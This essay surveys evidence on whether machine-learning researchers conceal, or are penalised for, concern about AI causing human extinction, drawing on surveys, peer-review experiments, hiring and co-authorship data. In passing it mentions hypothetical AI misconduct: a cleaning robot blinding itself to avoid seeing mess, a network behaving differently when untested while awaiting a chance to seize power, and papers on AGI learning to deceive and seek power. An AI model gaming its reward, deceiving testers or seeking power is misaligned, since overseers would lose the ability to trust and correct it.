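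Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would draw people with less email and more desire to be heard, "so more junior people". She also complained that it had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

An earlier survey supports her guess about juniors. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and received 524 replies. Those who replied had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it, and were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't. Mitchell worried that this would make the answers less wise, but it is less of a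 problem for studying whether researchers hide their views. Junior academics are the ones who supposedly do, so a confidential survey on that question should reach many of them.

Grace replied to the critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She didn't think this had to exclude other subjects. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assume. Her team had invited more people from more conferences in response to earlier complaints about small samples. This doesn't solve Dietterich's problem, because sceptics can refuse a larger survey just as easily.

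Surveys that ask broader questions find more support. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and 68 percent of respondents wanted the field to give it more priority. A similar survey in 2016 found 49 percent, but it used a different definition. Few people would object to robust systems, so most of the 68 percent may not have been thinking about extinction. Still, the figure suggests that the term "AI safety" was acceptable to most of the field by 2019, which is relevant to a student choosing how to describe her work.

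Zhang and colleagues also came closer to asking about speech than the other survey teams did. They asked respondents who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation decided to build them. Of all the researchers asked about these weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Fewer would presumably do so in practice, since people are braver in questionnaires than at work. But the answers suggest that many researchers can at least imagine publicly opposing their employer over a moral question.

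### Quiet from unfamiliarity

Researchers may also be quiet about extinction because they have never thought much about it. Field's survey of 111 people offers some support for this explanation, since those who knew more about the ideas behind AI safety were less likely to dismiss the danger. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, although the correlation was weak (-0.23).

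If most researchers who don't mention extinction simply have no opinion on it, rather than one they are hiding, a department could get them discussing it by running a good reading group.

However, Field found almost no correlation between agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and being familiar with instrumental convergence (0.09) or scalable oversight (0.06). Although 77 percent of respondents agreed with that statement, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Someone can hold both opinions by thinking that the danger deserves attention but that doomers exaggerate it. That person might find it awkward to discuss their views on extinction with either side.

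The correlations also can't show that learning about AI safety makes people worried. Worried people have more reason to read about it, and nearly a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms and worry a lot. Field tried to test the effect of information directly by randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions barely changed, though a few pages may not be enough to change a professional's mind, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Still, if ignorance were the main obstacle, one might have expected Russell's arguments to change more minds.

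Fear and unfamiliarity probably both keep some people quiet, but they would need different remedies. A lecture may prompt people who have never heard the argument to start talking about it, but people who are afraid will learn nothing new from it and will still be afraid afterwards.

### How psychologists measured self-silencing

Psychologists have measured self-silencing in their own profession. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 41 professors to find out which conclusions people in the field were afraid to discuss. They then surveyed 470 professors about ten of those conclusions, including the claim that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. Professors said how confident they were that each conclusion was true, how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it, and what they feared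 would happen if they did.

Some professors were completely certain that a given conclusion was true, and others were completely certain it was false. Those who were more confident in the taboo conclusions reported more self-censorship. This can contribute to pluralistic ignorance, because if believers keep quiet more than disbelievers do, people who follow the public discussion will underestimate the number of believers. Almost all the professors worried about social penalties for saying what they thought. But most opposed punishing colleagues over controversial research, so many may have feared a reaction that most of their peers wouldn't have had.

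Tenured psychology professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, and as much fear, even of losing their jobs. People who discuss the "doomer" label usually assume that junior researchers keep quiet and that job security lets people speak openly. That may be true in machine learning, but the psychology finding is a reason not to assume it without evidence.

Clark and colleagues relied on what professors said about themselves. A person can sincerely report holding back and still be fairly outspoken, and professors who resent taboos may have been more willing to answer. The topics were also politically charged in ways that extinction from AI mostly isn't, so the percentages don't transfer to machine learning, although the questions could.

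None of the surveys of AI researchers described here reports asking respondents whether they had withheld their views on extinction. A machine-learning version of the psychologists' survey would ask researchers how likely they think extinction is, what they believe their colleagues think, and whether they would share their own view with a supervisor or in a job talk. It should ask the same about other unpopular opinions, such as that most papers in the field are of dubious value. Otherwise, the results wouldn't show whether researchers are afraid to discuss extinction in particular or are just cautious because they need references.

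Some students might not trust even an anonymous form. A standard way around this is to divide respondents randomly into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed for NeurIPS", and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with those four plus "I have hidden my concern about extinction from my supervisor". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.3, about 20 percent of the second group have hidden their concern, though nobody can tell which ones. This method needs many respondents. With 250 in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 18 points either way, so a result of 20 percent could mean that almost nobody was hiding their concern or that more than a third were.

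## Whether reviewers penalise papers that mention extinction risk

No published experiment seems to have compared how reviewers treat the same paper with and without extinction risk as a stated motivation. The evidence consists of a few individual cases, some authors' explanations of their own wording, and experiments on other kinds of reviewer bias. Peer review leaves a written record, so a penalty for mentioning extinction should be easier to find there than elsewhere.

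### How reviewers can guess an author's views

Double-blind review hides who wrote a paper but not the motivation the paper gives for the work. Suppose two teams submit the same method for checking whether a neural network behaves differently when nobody is testing it. One team presents it as a way to catch faults in medical software, and the other as a way to catch an AI that is waiting for a chance to seize power. A reviewer who finds the idea of an AI takeover silly might give the second paper a lower score.

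Vocabulary can have the same effect. "Robustness" and "reliability" are ordinary engineering words, while "x-risk" (short for existential risk) and "deceptive alignment" come from writing about AI takeover. Safety researchers also cite some works from that literature, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and posts on LessWrong. A reviewer may object to citing a blog post on any subject because it wasn't peer-reviewed, but this objection affects safety researchers more than most because many of their ideas first appeared on blogs. A reviewer who has seen the authors' names on a preprint may also know what they have said about extinction.

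Mentioning extinction risk could also help a paper in review. NeurIPS asks reviewers to bid on the papers they would like to review. Reviewers interested in AI takeover will probably bid on papers about it, while those who find it ridiculous will probably choose something else. A paper that mentions extinction might therefore get friendlier reviewers than it otherwise would.

### Accepted and rejected papers

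The best-known complaint about a rejection comes from Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argued that artificial general intelligence trained like today's best models could learn to deceive people and seek power. ICML rejected the paper in 2023. Ngo wrote on Twitter that ICML had found its key concerns too "speculative" and the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". His words are preserved in *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a forum for mocking rationalists. A more sympathetic writer on an effective altruist forum said that the reviewers had liked the paper and the chair had overruled them.

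A chair can call a paper speculative without being prejudiced against its authors. ICML's criteria at the time included how far authors had objectively established their results. But Ngo said the conference also allowed position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Nobody seems to have checked whether the chair accepted equally speculative position papers on other subjects, which would be a double standard.

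The people mocking Ngo were less careful to separate the paper from its origins. One commenter said the point of gatekeepers was to "keep the barbarians out", which openly supports rejecting work because of who produced it. But the commenters were anonymous, and it isn't known whether any of them review for ICML.

ICLR, another leading conference, accepted the paper for 2024, after Ngo and colleagues had changed how they introduced it. In the 2022 abstract, they made "a case for expecting" that AGI systems could learn very undesirable goals unless people made a substantial effort to prevent it. In the ICLR abstract, they called the work a position paper about the "technical difficulty" of aligning "hypothetical AGI systems" (Ngo et al., 2024). The more cautious wording may have helped, but so may other revisions, different reviewers, or another year of progress in AI.

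ICML has accepted at least one paper with existential risk in its title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). The paper argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without the sudden takeover that AI safety researchers usually discuss. David Krueger, who had complained two years earlier about the field's dismissiveness, was a co-author. ICML had opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. Neither conference seems to have published acceptance rates by topic, so it isn't clear whether papers about extinction do better or worse there than papers on other topics, such as copyright.

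Journals have published the argument too. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published a paper in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the same association whose panel had found such warnings too alarmist in 2009. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen says that the paper identifies six assumptions that together imply a sufficiently advanced agent would cause everyone to die. These papers show that work mentioning extinction can be published, but reviewers might still penalise it, because a very good paper could lose a point for its motivation and still be accepted.

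A large comparison would be more useful than examples, and some of the data for it is public. ICLR posts its reviews on the OpenReview website, including those of rejected papers. Someone could collect every paper that mentions extinction, read the reviewers' objections, and compare the scores with those of similar papers. No such study seems to exist, and neither do acceptance rates for papers motivated by extinction risk. A conference's acceptance rate for safety papers would be a poor substitute, since most of them don't mention extinction. In 2025, ICLR also put alignment and safety in the same subject area as fairness and privacy.

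Even if papers that mention extinction were accepted less often, hostility to the topic would be only one possible explanation. These papers may also contain more theory and fewer experiments. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announce a journal for foundational alignment research, which they think conferences serve badly. They blame a shortage of suitable reviewers and the habit of judging papers by whether they improve scores on standard benchmarks, and they don't mention hostility to extinction concern. A reviewer may reject a proof about rational agents simply because they can't follow it.

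An editor can easily avoid a subject without disliking it. When a reader asked whether a planned journal for alignment research would accept speculative philosophy, the organisers replied that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal. If people who want to publish alignment research worry about looking soft, a conference chair with no interest in the subject may well worry too.

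Some safety researchers don't submit their work for peer review. In an online debate about this, one argued that the effort of getting results into a machine-learning conference could halve the amount of research some people do. His opponent replied that reviewers would quickly dismiss much of the unreviewed work because it repeats earlier research that the researchers haven't read.

### Writing "robustness" and meaning catastrophe

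Goffman used "covering" to mean keeping a known discredited trait from standing out. A safety researcher can cover by writing about "robustness" or "reliability" when the failure they have in mind is a catastrophe. The term fits blind review a little loosely, because the reviewer may not know about the trait. Readers usually can't tell when an author is covering, so the best evidence comes from authors who admit it.

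*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, describes promising areas of research. In a later post on an effective altruist forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post then presented many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk. This is good evidence that Hendrycks left out a full discussion because he expected a bad reception. It doesn't establish that he would have got one, or that Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt had the same reason.

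*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Schulman and Steinhardt also helped to write, is a harder case. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It might disable its own vision so that it can't find any mess.
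- It might throw out things that belong to someone, because asking the owner every time would take too long.
- It might experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It might learn habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

Researchers can study a robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing dirt without believing in superintelligence, even though the robot has the same basic fault as a superintelligent system that seizes control of its own reward. Amodei and colleagues noted that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent agents, and argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They added that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation, as some critics had pointed out. They also expected problems like the robot's to become more important as AI became more capable.

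The paper doesn't conceal the connection with superintelligence. Amodei has since become one of the most prominent people to warn about catastrophe, but his later warnings aren't evidence of what he believed in 2016, so they don't show that he was hiding his concerns. He and his co-authors may have sincerely thought that experiments on small problems were the best way to make progress, even if they also knew that precise questions would sound more respectable.

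The framing made the work useful to people with other concerns. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched each of three problems to a real case. They focused on difficulties the technical descriptions had left out, such as the social setting in which people use a system. This would have been much harder with a paper about the end of the world, because there are no past cases to examine.

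Direct discussion of extinction was still rare in technical research agendas several years later. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote that they knew of none that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Some researchers probably played down their worry about extinction when writing these agendas, but others weren't worried about it or thought it had no place in a list of technical problems.

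Informal advice to safety researchers has often been to play down extinction risk. One doctoral student, who had discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, said it was easier not to mention extinction unless someone asked. He found that people who had never heard how AI might kill everyone tended to think he wanted attention or wasn't doing serious research. They responded much better to technical problems and to familiar dangers such as deliberate misuse. He also said that most of his conversations went well and that academics were becoming more open to the subject, so his advice was as much about explaining an unfamiliar idea as about avoiding contempt.

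Other people have tried to get authors to state the connection. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote a guide to analysing how AI research affects existential risk, using methods that engineers apply to hazards in large systems. That year a workshop at NeurIPS offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, on top of $50,000 for the best papers. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise the subject. They evidently thought authors needed encouragement, but we can't tell from a prize whether people had been afraid to discuss extinction or had just never thought about it.

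If authors often leave their concern about extinction out of their papers, a penalty for mentioning it is harder to detect, because reviewers can't mark down a motivation they never see. Newcomers could also read hundreds of safety papers and wrongly conclude that hardly anyone in the field worries about extinction.

### What peer-reviewed safety papers are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, studied what AI safety researchers publish. They found 2,666 papers by searching the databases Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 after removing papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't clearly give the need for safe AI as part of their motivation, or applied only to one narrow use.

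They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a system less accurate. Other groups covered systems that people can't monitor, adversarial attacks (deliberately feeding a system misleading data), and robots that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk, mostly with theoretical arguments about superintelligent systems and how to contain them. Kasirzadeh's article about the review, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), put these at "only a very small fraction" of the total. About two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk.

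The small number doesn't mean that reviewers reject papers about extinction, because the review mostly covered work that had already passed peer review and has no record of rejected papers. The number would be small if researchers wrote few papers on extinction, published them on forums, or left the word out. The search terms also influenced the result, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", but not for "extinction" or "catastrophe". "Robust" brings in a lot of work on noisy data by people who may never have considered themselves safety researchers. The two researchers acknowledge that leaving out most preprints and all forum posts excluded a significant part of the field.

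Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude instead that people shouldn't equate AI safety with preventing extinction. They argue that doing so may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, lead the public to think safety matters only in extreme scenarios, and make people who doubt those scenarios resist safety measures in general. They also say the dispute has created a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere". However, Kasirzadeh calls existential risk "a legitimate research topic" that she has addressed in other work, and the paper describes it as a significant area of research.

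On this argument, talk of extinction drives out people who could help make AI safer, whereas the usual complaint about the "doomer" label is that colleagues drive out people who worry about extinction. Both may happen at once. An engineer who studies noisy sensors might avoid the term "AI safety" because she disagrees with doomers, or because she doesn't want to be mistaken for one. The second reason would be a response to stigma by association. But the review counted papers, not people who stayed away, so it can't show how often talk of extinction puts researchers off.

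### What experiments have found about reviewers

Reviewers are influenced by information that should be irrelevant. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested this on the 500 submissions to a 2017 conference on web search and data mining (*Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, 2017). For each submission, two reviewers could see the authors' names and two couldn't. When reviewers knew the names, the odds of a favourable recommendation were about 1.6 times as high for a paper with a famous author or one from a top university, and about 2.1 times as high for one from a top company.

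This experiment is a good argument for hiding names from reviewers, but its implications for papers about extinction are mixed. If a preprint reveals that Bengio wrote a paper, his reputation may help it more than his views on extinction hurt it, whereas an unknown student would get no such help.

Michael Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977) is closer to the question because he varied a paper's results while keeping its methods the same. He sent manuscripts about an experiment on whether rewards reduce people's interest in an activity to 75 reviewers for a psychology journal whose readers generally believed in the value of rewards. Some manuscripts reported results that the reviewers would like, and others reported results that they wouldn't. Reviewers gave the methods much lower marks when the results went against their beliefs. Mahoney had also accidentally left a small inconsistency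 in the manuscripts. About 70 percent of the reviewers who got unwelcome results noticed it, compared with about a quarter of those who got welcome ones.

A reviewer who thinks extinction concern is nonsense might search for errors in the same way. But Mahoney's study was small, and he varied the paper's findings rather than its stated motivation. Reviewers may care less about a sentence in the introduction than about a result that contradicts their own work.

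Chance also has a large effect on decisions. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the NeurIPS programme in 2014, sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Arbitrariness of peer review* (2015) analyses the 166 papers that both committees reviewed and reports that one committee would have rejected 60 percent of the papers the other accepted. The conference repeated the experiment with 10 percent of its submissions in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues found that the two committees disagreed about 23 percent of papers, and that about half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran its review again (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

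If the two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree about 37.5 percent of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). If they judged quality perfectly, they would never disagree. The actual rate of 23 percent means that both quality and luck affect decisions. When one conference rejects a paper and the next accepts it, as happened with Ngo's, the change may be due entirely to luck. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that rejection shouldn't discourage authors too much.

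Random disagreement among reviewers makes any single rejection nearly useless as evidence of a penalty. A large enough study could still detect a penalty, because luck helps about as many papers as it hurts, while a penalty only hurts them.

### An experiment that would settle it

Conference organisers could test whether reviewers penalise papers that mention extinction risk. They would ask technical safety researchers for permission to submit two versions of a paper, identical except for a few sentences in the abstract and introduction. One version would say that the method could help prevent AI from causing human extinction, and the other that it could help prevent expensive failures. The paper would need to have the same technical value either way, so papers whose contribution depends on the extinction threat would be poorly suited to the test. A third version, which mentioned a different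 distant goal such as curing dementia, would show whether reviewers object to extinction in particular or to any distant goal.

The simplest design gives each paper one version at random and compares acceptance rates. Suppose reviewers accept 25 percent of the papers without the extinction motivation (p₁) and 20 percent of those with it (p₂). The number of papers needed in each group is approximately:

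n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent limit on the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The sample size is then 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 papers in each group. The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a penalty half as large would take about four times as many papers.

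Comparing scores would take fewer papers than comparing acceptance rates, because a decision to accept or reject leaves out most of what the reviewers said. If a paper's average score falls from 7 to 6.5 and it still gets in, the acceptance rate doesn't change. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, a fall in acceptance from 25 to 20 percent corresponds to a drop of about 0.17 standard deviations. The formula for comparing averages is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the drop in standard deviations, which gives about 560 papers in each group.

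Sending both versions of every paper to separate committees would save more, because both groups would then contain equally good papers. The table assumes that the committees disagree about 23 percent of papers, as they did in 2021, and that their average scores correlate at 0.5.

| Design | Comparing acceptances | Comparing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper gets one version | About 1,090 papers in each group | About 560 papers in each group |
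| Each paper gets both versions | About 720 papers, each reviewed twice | About 280 papers, each reviewed twice |

NeurIPS had nearly 900 papers reviewed twice in 2021, so the organisers could handle even 720. Finding enough suitable papers would be harder, because the 2021 experiment drew on every subject at the conference. Roytburg and Miller counted 6,442 safety and ethics papers, but these came from several years and many would be unsuitable. A study of 280 papers looks possible at one large conference, particularly if authors had nothing to lose by taking part. Accepting a paper if either committee wanted it, as NeurIPS did in 2014, would protect them.

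NeurIPS is running a study in 2026 of how reviewers use language models, which suggests that organisers are still willing to experiment on reviewing. To test how reviewers respond when a paper gives extinction risk as its motivation, organisers would have to ask authors not to post preprints, because reviewers could find the other version of the abstract there. They would also have to decide what reviewers see when they bid on papers. If reviewers bid after reading the altered abstracts, sceptics could avoid the papers that mention extinction, and the test would measure what happens to such papers in practice. If organisers assigned reviewers first and showed them the motivation afterwards, the test would measure how comparable reviewers react to it.

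## Hiring, supervision and collaboration

Supervisors, hiring committees and potential co-authors know whom they are judging but leave few records of their decisions, so most of the evidence on supervision is testimony. The fullest account comes from David Krueger, who wrote the memoir *Diary of a Doomer*.

### Disagreeing with a supervisor

When Krueger began his master's degree in Montreal in 2013, he kept quiet about his worries about AI, partly because he was busy learning to program and partly because he wasn't sure how people would react. He remembers the subject first coming up over drinks, when someone from his laboratory asked what would happen after AI surpassed humans. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as though he were crazy.

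One of Krueger's supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, now a leading advocate for reducing the risk. At the time, Krueger recalls, Bengio thought the worries came from people who "read too much science fiction". After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Bengio went on Canadian radio to play them down. He sent the interview to his research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied to the list that he agreed more with "the alarmists". The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

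The memoir doesn't mention Bengio punishing Krueger for contradicting him in front of the whole group. Bengio replied eleven times, which is a lot of attention for a busy professor to give a student's objection. He soon decided that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably work on it, although he thought other problems were more pressing. Krueger continued to train under him and two other professors until 2021. Krueger does complain of ridicule, saying that virtually everyone he talked to about extinction in the early years mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

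Krueger reproduces his email to the list, so this part of his account doesn't depend only on his memory. But it concerns one student and a supervisor who turned out to be unusually willing to change his mind.

### Finding a supervisor

A more basic problem for many applicants is that their university has nobody who works on AI safety. Four doctoral students discussed this in November 2021 on a panel transcribed in *AI Safety Applying to Graduate Studies*. One panellist thought applicants put too much weight on finding a specialist. A paper on AI safety often differs from other papers only in how it frames the problem, so a good supervisor in a neighbouring subject may serve a student better than a mediocre one in the right subject. A professor who turns a student down for lack of expertise isn't penalising the student's beliefs, though the student may not be able to tell why they were rejected.

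Competition also explains many rejections. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia "is not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Plenty of people are still trying to enter safety research, even if the label frightens some young people away, as Jasmine Sun fears.

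Some professors have changed subject to meet demand from students and funders. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that this demand had pushed some language researchers towards mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Students in this field can do work that matters for preventing a catastrophe even if their supervisor never thinks about one.

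Supervisors may also worry that these students will leave. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post for people interested in safety, points out that they can drop out if something better comes along. It warns that doing so might upset the supervisor and harm the safety community, but attributes the problem to very independent people in general. Still, some people worried about extinction have a particular reason to leave. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers.

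A professor who has lost two students to AI companies can reasonably ask an applicant whether they intend to finish the degree. But it is stereotyping to reject the applicant without asking, on the assumption that every doomer expects the world to end before graduation.

Professors also have their own careers to think about. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, a doctoral student notes that academics care about publishing and citations. A supervisor may therefore steer an advisee towards a narrower problem because it will make a better paper. The doctoral student also admits that academics may have seemed more open over the years partly because he became better at these conversations, or because people trusted him more as he became more senior.

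### Letters, shortlists and fit

Krueger argued with Bengio in front of the laboratory, and would eventually need references from people who had read the argument. His referees did not stop him from getting a post at Cambridge in 2021, but nobody outside the process knows whether they mentioned his views. None of the accounts described here reveals what a recommendation letter contained.

Recommendation letters are hard to interpret even when researchers can read them. If professors write less warmly about students who worry about extinction from AI, those students might have done weaker work. Researchers could make a fairer comparison between letters that the same professor wrote for students with similar publications, some of whom had spoken publicly about extinction and some of whom hadn't. This would still miss the phone calls that committee members make to people they know.

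Hiring committees also consider whether a candidate fits the department. Poor fit can mean that the department needs someone to teach computer vision, which is a good reason to reject a safety researcher, or that its members don't want to spend decades around the candidate.

A survey about politics suggests that many academics think a colleague's opinions affect how well they fit in. *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), which covered 6,269 faculty members at 55 American colleges, found that 71 percent thought a liberal would fit well in their department, but only 20 percent thought a conservative would. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which ran the survey, campaigns for free speech and so has an interest in finding intolerance. Someone who predicts that a conservative would fit in poorly might also still vote to hire one. The figures can't be applied to doomers, but researchers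 could easily ask computer scientists how well a colleague who had signed a statement about extinction would fit in.

The need for people to teach AI safety may now help some job candidates who worry about human extinction from AI. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 percent in 2025 (about 1,290). A department that wants to teach the subject may hire a doomer because they are the best person available, even if most of its members find the doomer's views silly.

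Many potential candidates never apply for faculty jobs. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry if they want to study the most advanced models. The article puts the cost of training one in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, more than any computer science department can spend. Non-profits offer more freedom than companies and move faster than universities. People who think the danger is close have particular reason to value speed, so professors worried about human extinction might be scarce even if every hiring committee were fair.

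### What successful careers can show

Krueger moved from Cambridge to the University of Montreal in 2024 as an assistant professor with a research chair. He had argued about extinction there on and off since he was a student, and in 2023 he had initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement, so his new colleagues almost certainly knew his views. His appointment shows that a university will hire an open doomer. But one of Montreal's most eminent professors had come to share his concern, so the case might not be typical.

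Even a long list of such appointments couldn't rule out a penalty. If 40 candidates concerned about extinction and 40 equally good candidates without that concern applied for jobs, 8 of the first group and 12 of the second might succeed. The 8 would make an impressive list, although their group got a third fewer jobs than the other. To detect this, a researcher would need to know about the 32 unsuccessful candidates in the first group and how good they were.

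Counting professors of AI safety would be even less informative. Boston University has hired Saphra, whose field many people consider safety research, but her field doesn't show whether she worries about extinction. She compared academics' traditional suspicion of alignment researchers to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The number of safety posts could rise every year while hiring committees kept avoiding anyone who sounded like a believer in extinction risk.

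It might be more informative to compare the work people publish after they are hired. If committees demand more from doomers than from other candidates, the doomers they hire should publish better work, on average, than colleagues hired at the same time. Citations would be a poor measure of quality, because a growing field produces more of them for everyone in it. Independent experts would have to judge the papers, ideally without knowing who wrote them.

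### Tenure, and a lesson from UFOs

Tenure gives an American professor a permanent post, and colleagues in the department usually vote on whether to recommend it. By then they have known the candidate for years and can easily find an academic reason to vote no. In FIRE's survey, faculty without tenure were 9 percentage points more likely to hide their political views than faculty with it. The difference was modest, and there was none in the survey of psychology professors. Many academics evidently stay careful after getting tenure.

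Marissa Yingling and colleagues have studied an even more embarrassing subject, unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. Their first survey, in 2023, went to tenured and tenure-track faculty in 14 disciplines. In the University of Virginia's *Despite Stigma, UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They’ve Had Strange Sightings*, Bell, one of the researchers, said that most people put extraterrestrials in the same category as Bigfoot and ghosts. People similarly associate concern about extinction with the *Terminator* films, which many of the researchers Gates interviewed resented.

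*Unidentified aerial phenomena observations reported by almost one fifth of academic survey respondents* (2023) found that respondents were more curious about UAP than sceptical or indifferent, and were more willing to engage with research on the subject if others they considered reputable in their field did so. The Center for AI Safety hoped for a similar effect when it collected the signatures of famous scientists.

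Inverse's *Scientists are curious about UAPs too* reports that only 1,460 of the more than 39,000 people the team contacted answered the survey. People who were interested in UAP, or thought they had seen one, probably answered more often than sceptics. One professor replied that just getting the email was "insulting", and 14 asked whether it was spam.

In a 2024 follow-up, Yingling and colleagues asked faculty whether research on UAP would harm a colleague's tenure case and, separately, how they would vote on such a case themselves. The same two questions would work well for concern about extinction, and would fill a gap left by the survey of language researchers, which covered only beliefs. If most computer scientists expected a doomer's tenure case to suffer but few would vote against it, this would suggest that they overestimate one another's hostility.

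It wouldn't prove it, however, because a few opponents can be enough to block a case. If each professor has a 10 percent chance of opposing a doomer, and they decide independently, a committee of eight has a 57 percent chance of containing at least one opponent (1 − 0.9⁸). Where one determined opponent can block a case, most people would be right to expect trouble even though nine in ten professors would vote fairly. People may also say in a survey that they would vote fairly and then not do so. And UAP research is a topic, whereas concern about extinction is a belief that a computer vision professor might hold without ever writing about it.

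### Who writes papers with whom

According to *Diary of a Doomer*, by about 2016 other researchers had mostly stopped mocking Krueger and treated his subject with polite respect. When strangers at conferences asked what he did, he said he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They said that was cool and told him about their own work on computer vision or graph neural networks. Krueger felt they were changing the subject to avoid discussing his beliefs, as people do with a member of a cult. They might equally have responded this way to anyone whose research they didn't share, but in either case the conversations were unlikely to lead to co-authored work.

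Roytburg and Miller's study gives the best figures on collaboration, though it compares AI safety with AI ethics rather than doomers with everyone else. Besides counting the links within each field, they measured how many steps separate pairs of authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author but haven't written a paper together are two steps apart. The table gives the share of pairs that can be connected in a given number of steps, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

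| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, 21.5 percent of mixed pairs were within five steps of each other. The actual figure was 16.9 percent, so the two fields are further apart than chance would make them. However, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, which would be surprising if ethics researchers were shunning safety researchers. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for the other two kinds of pair is no longer statistically significant.

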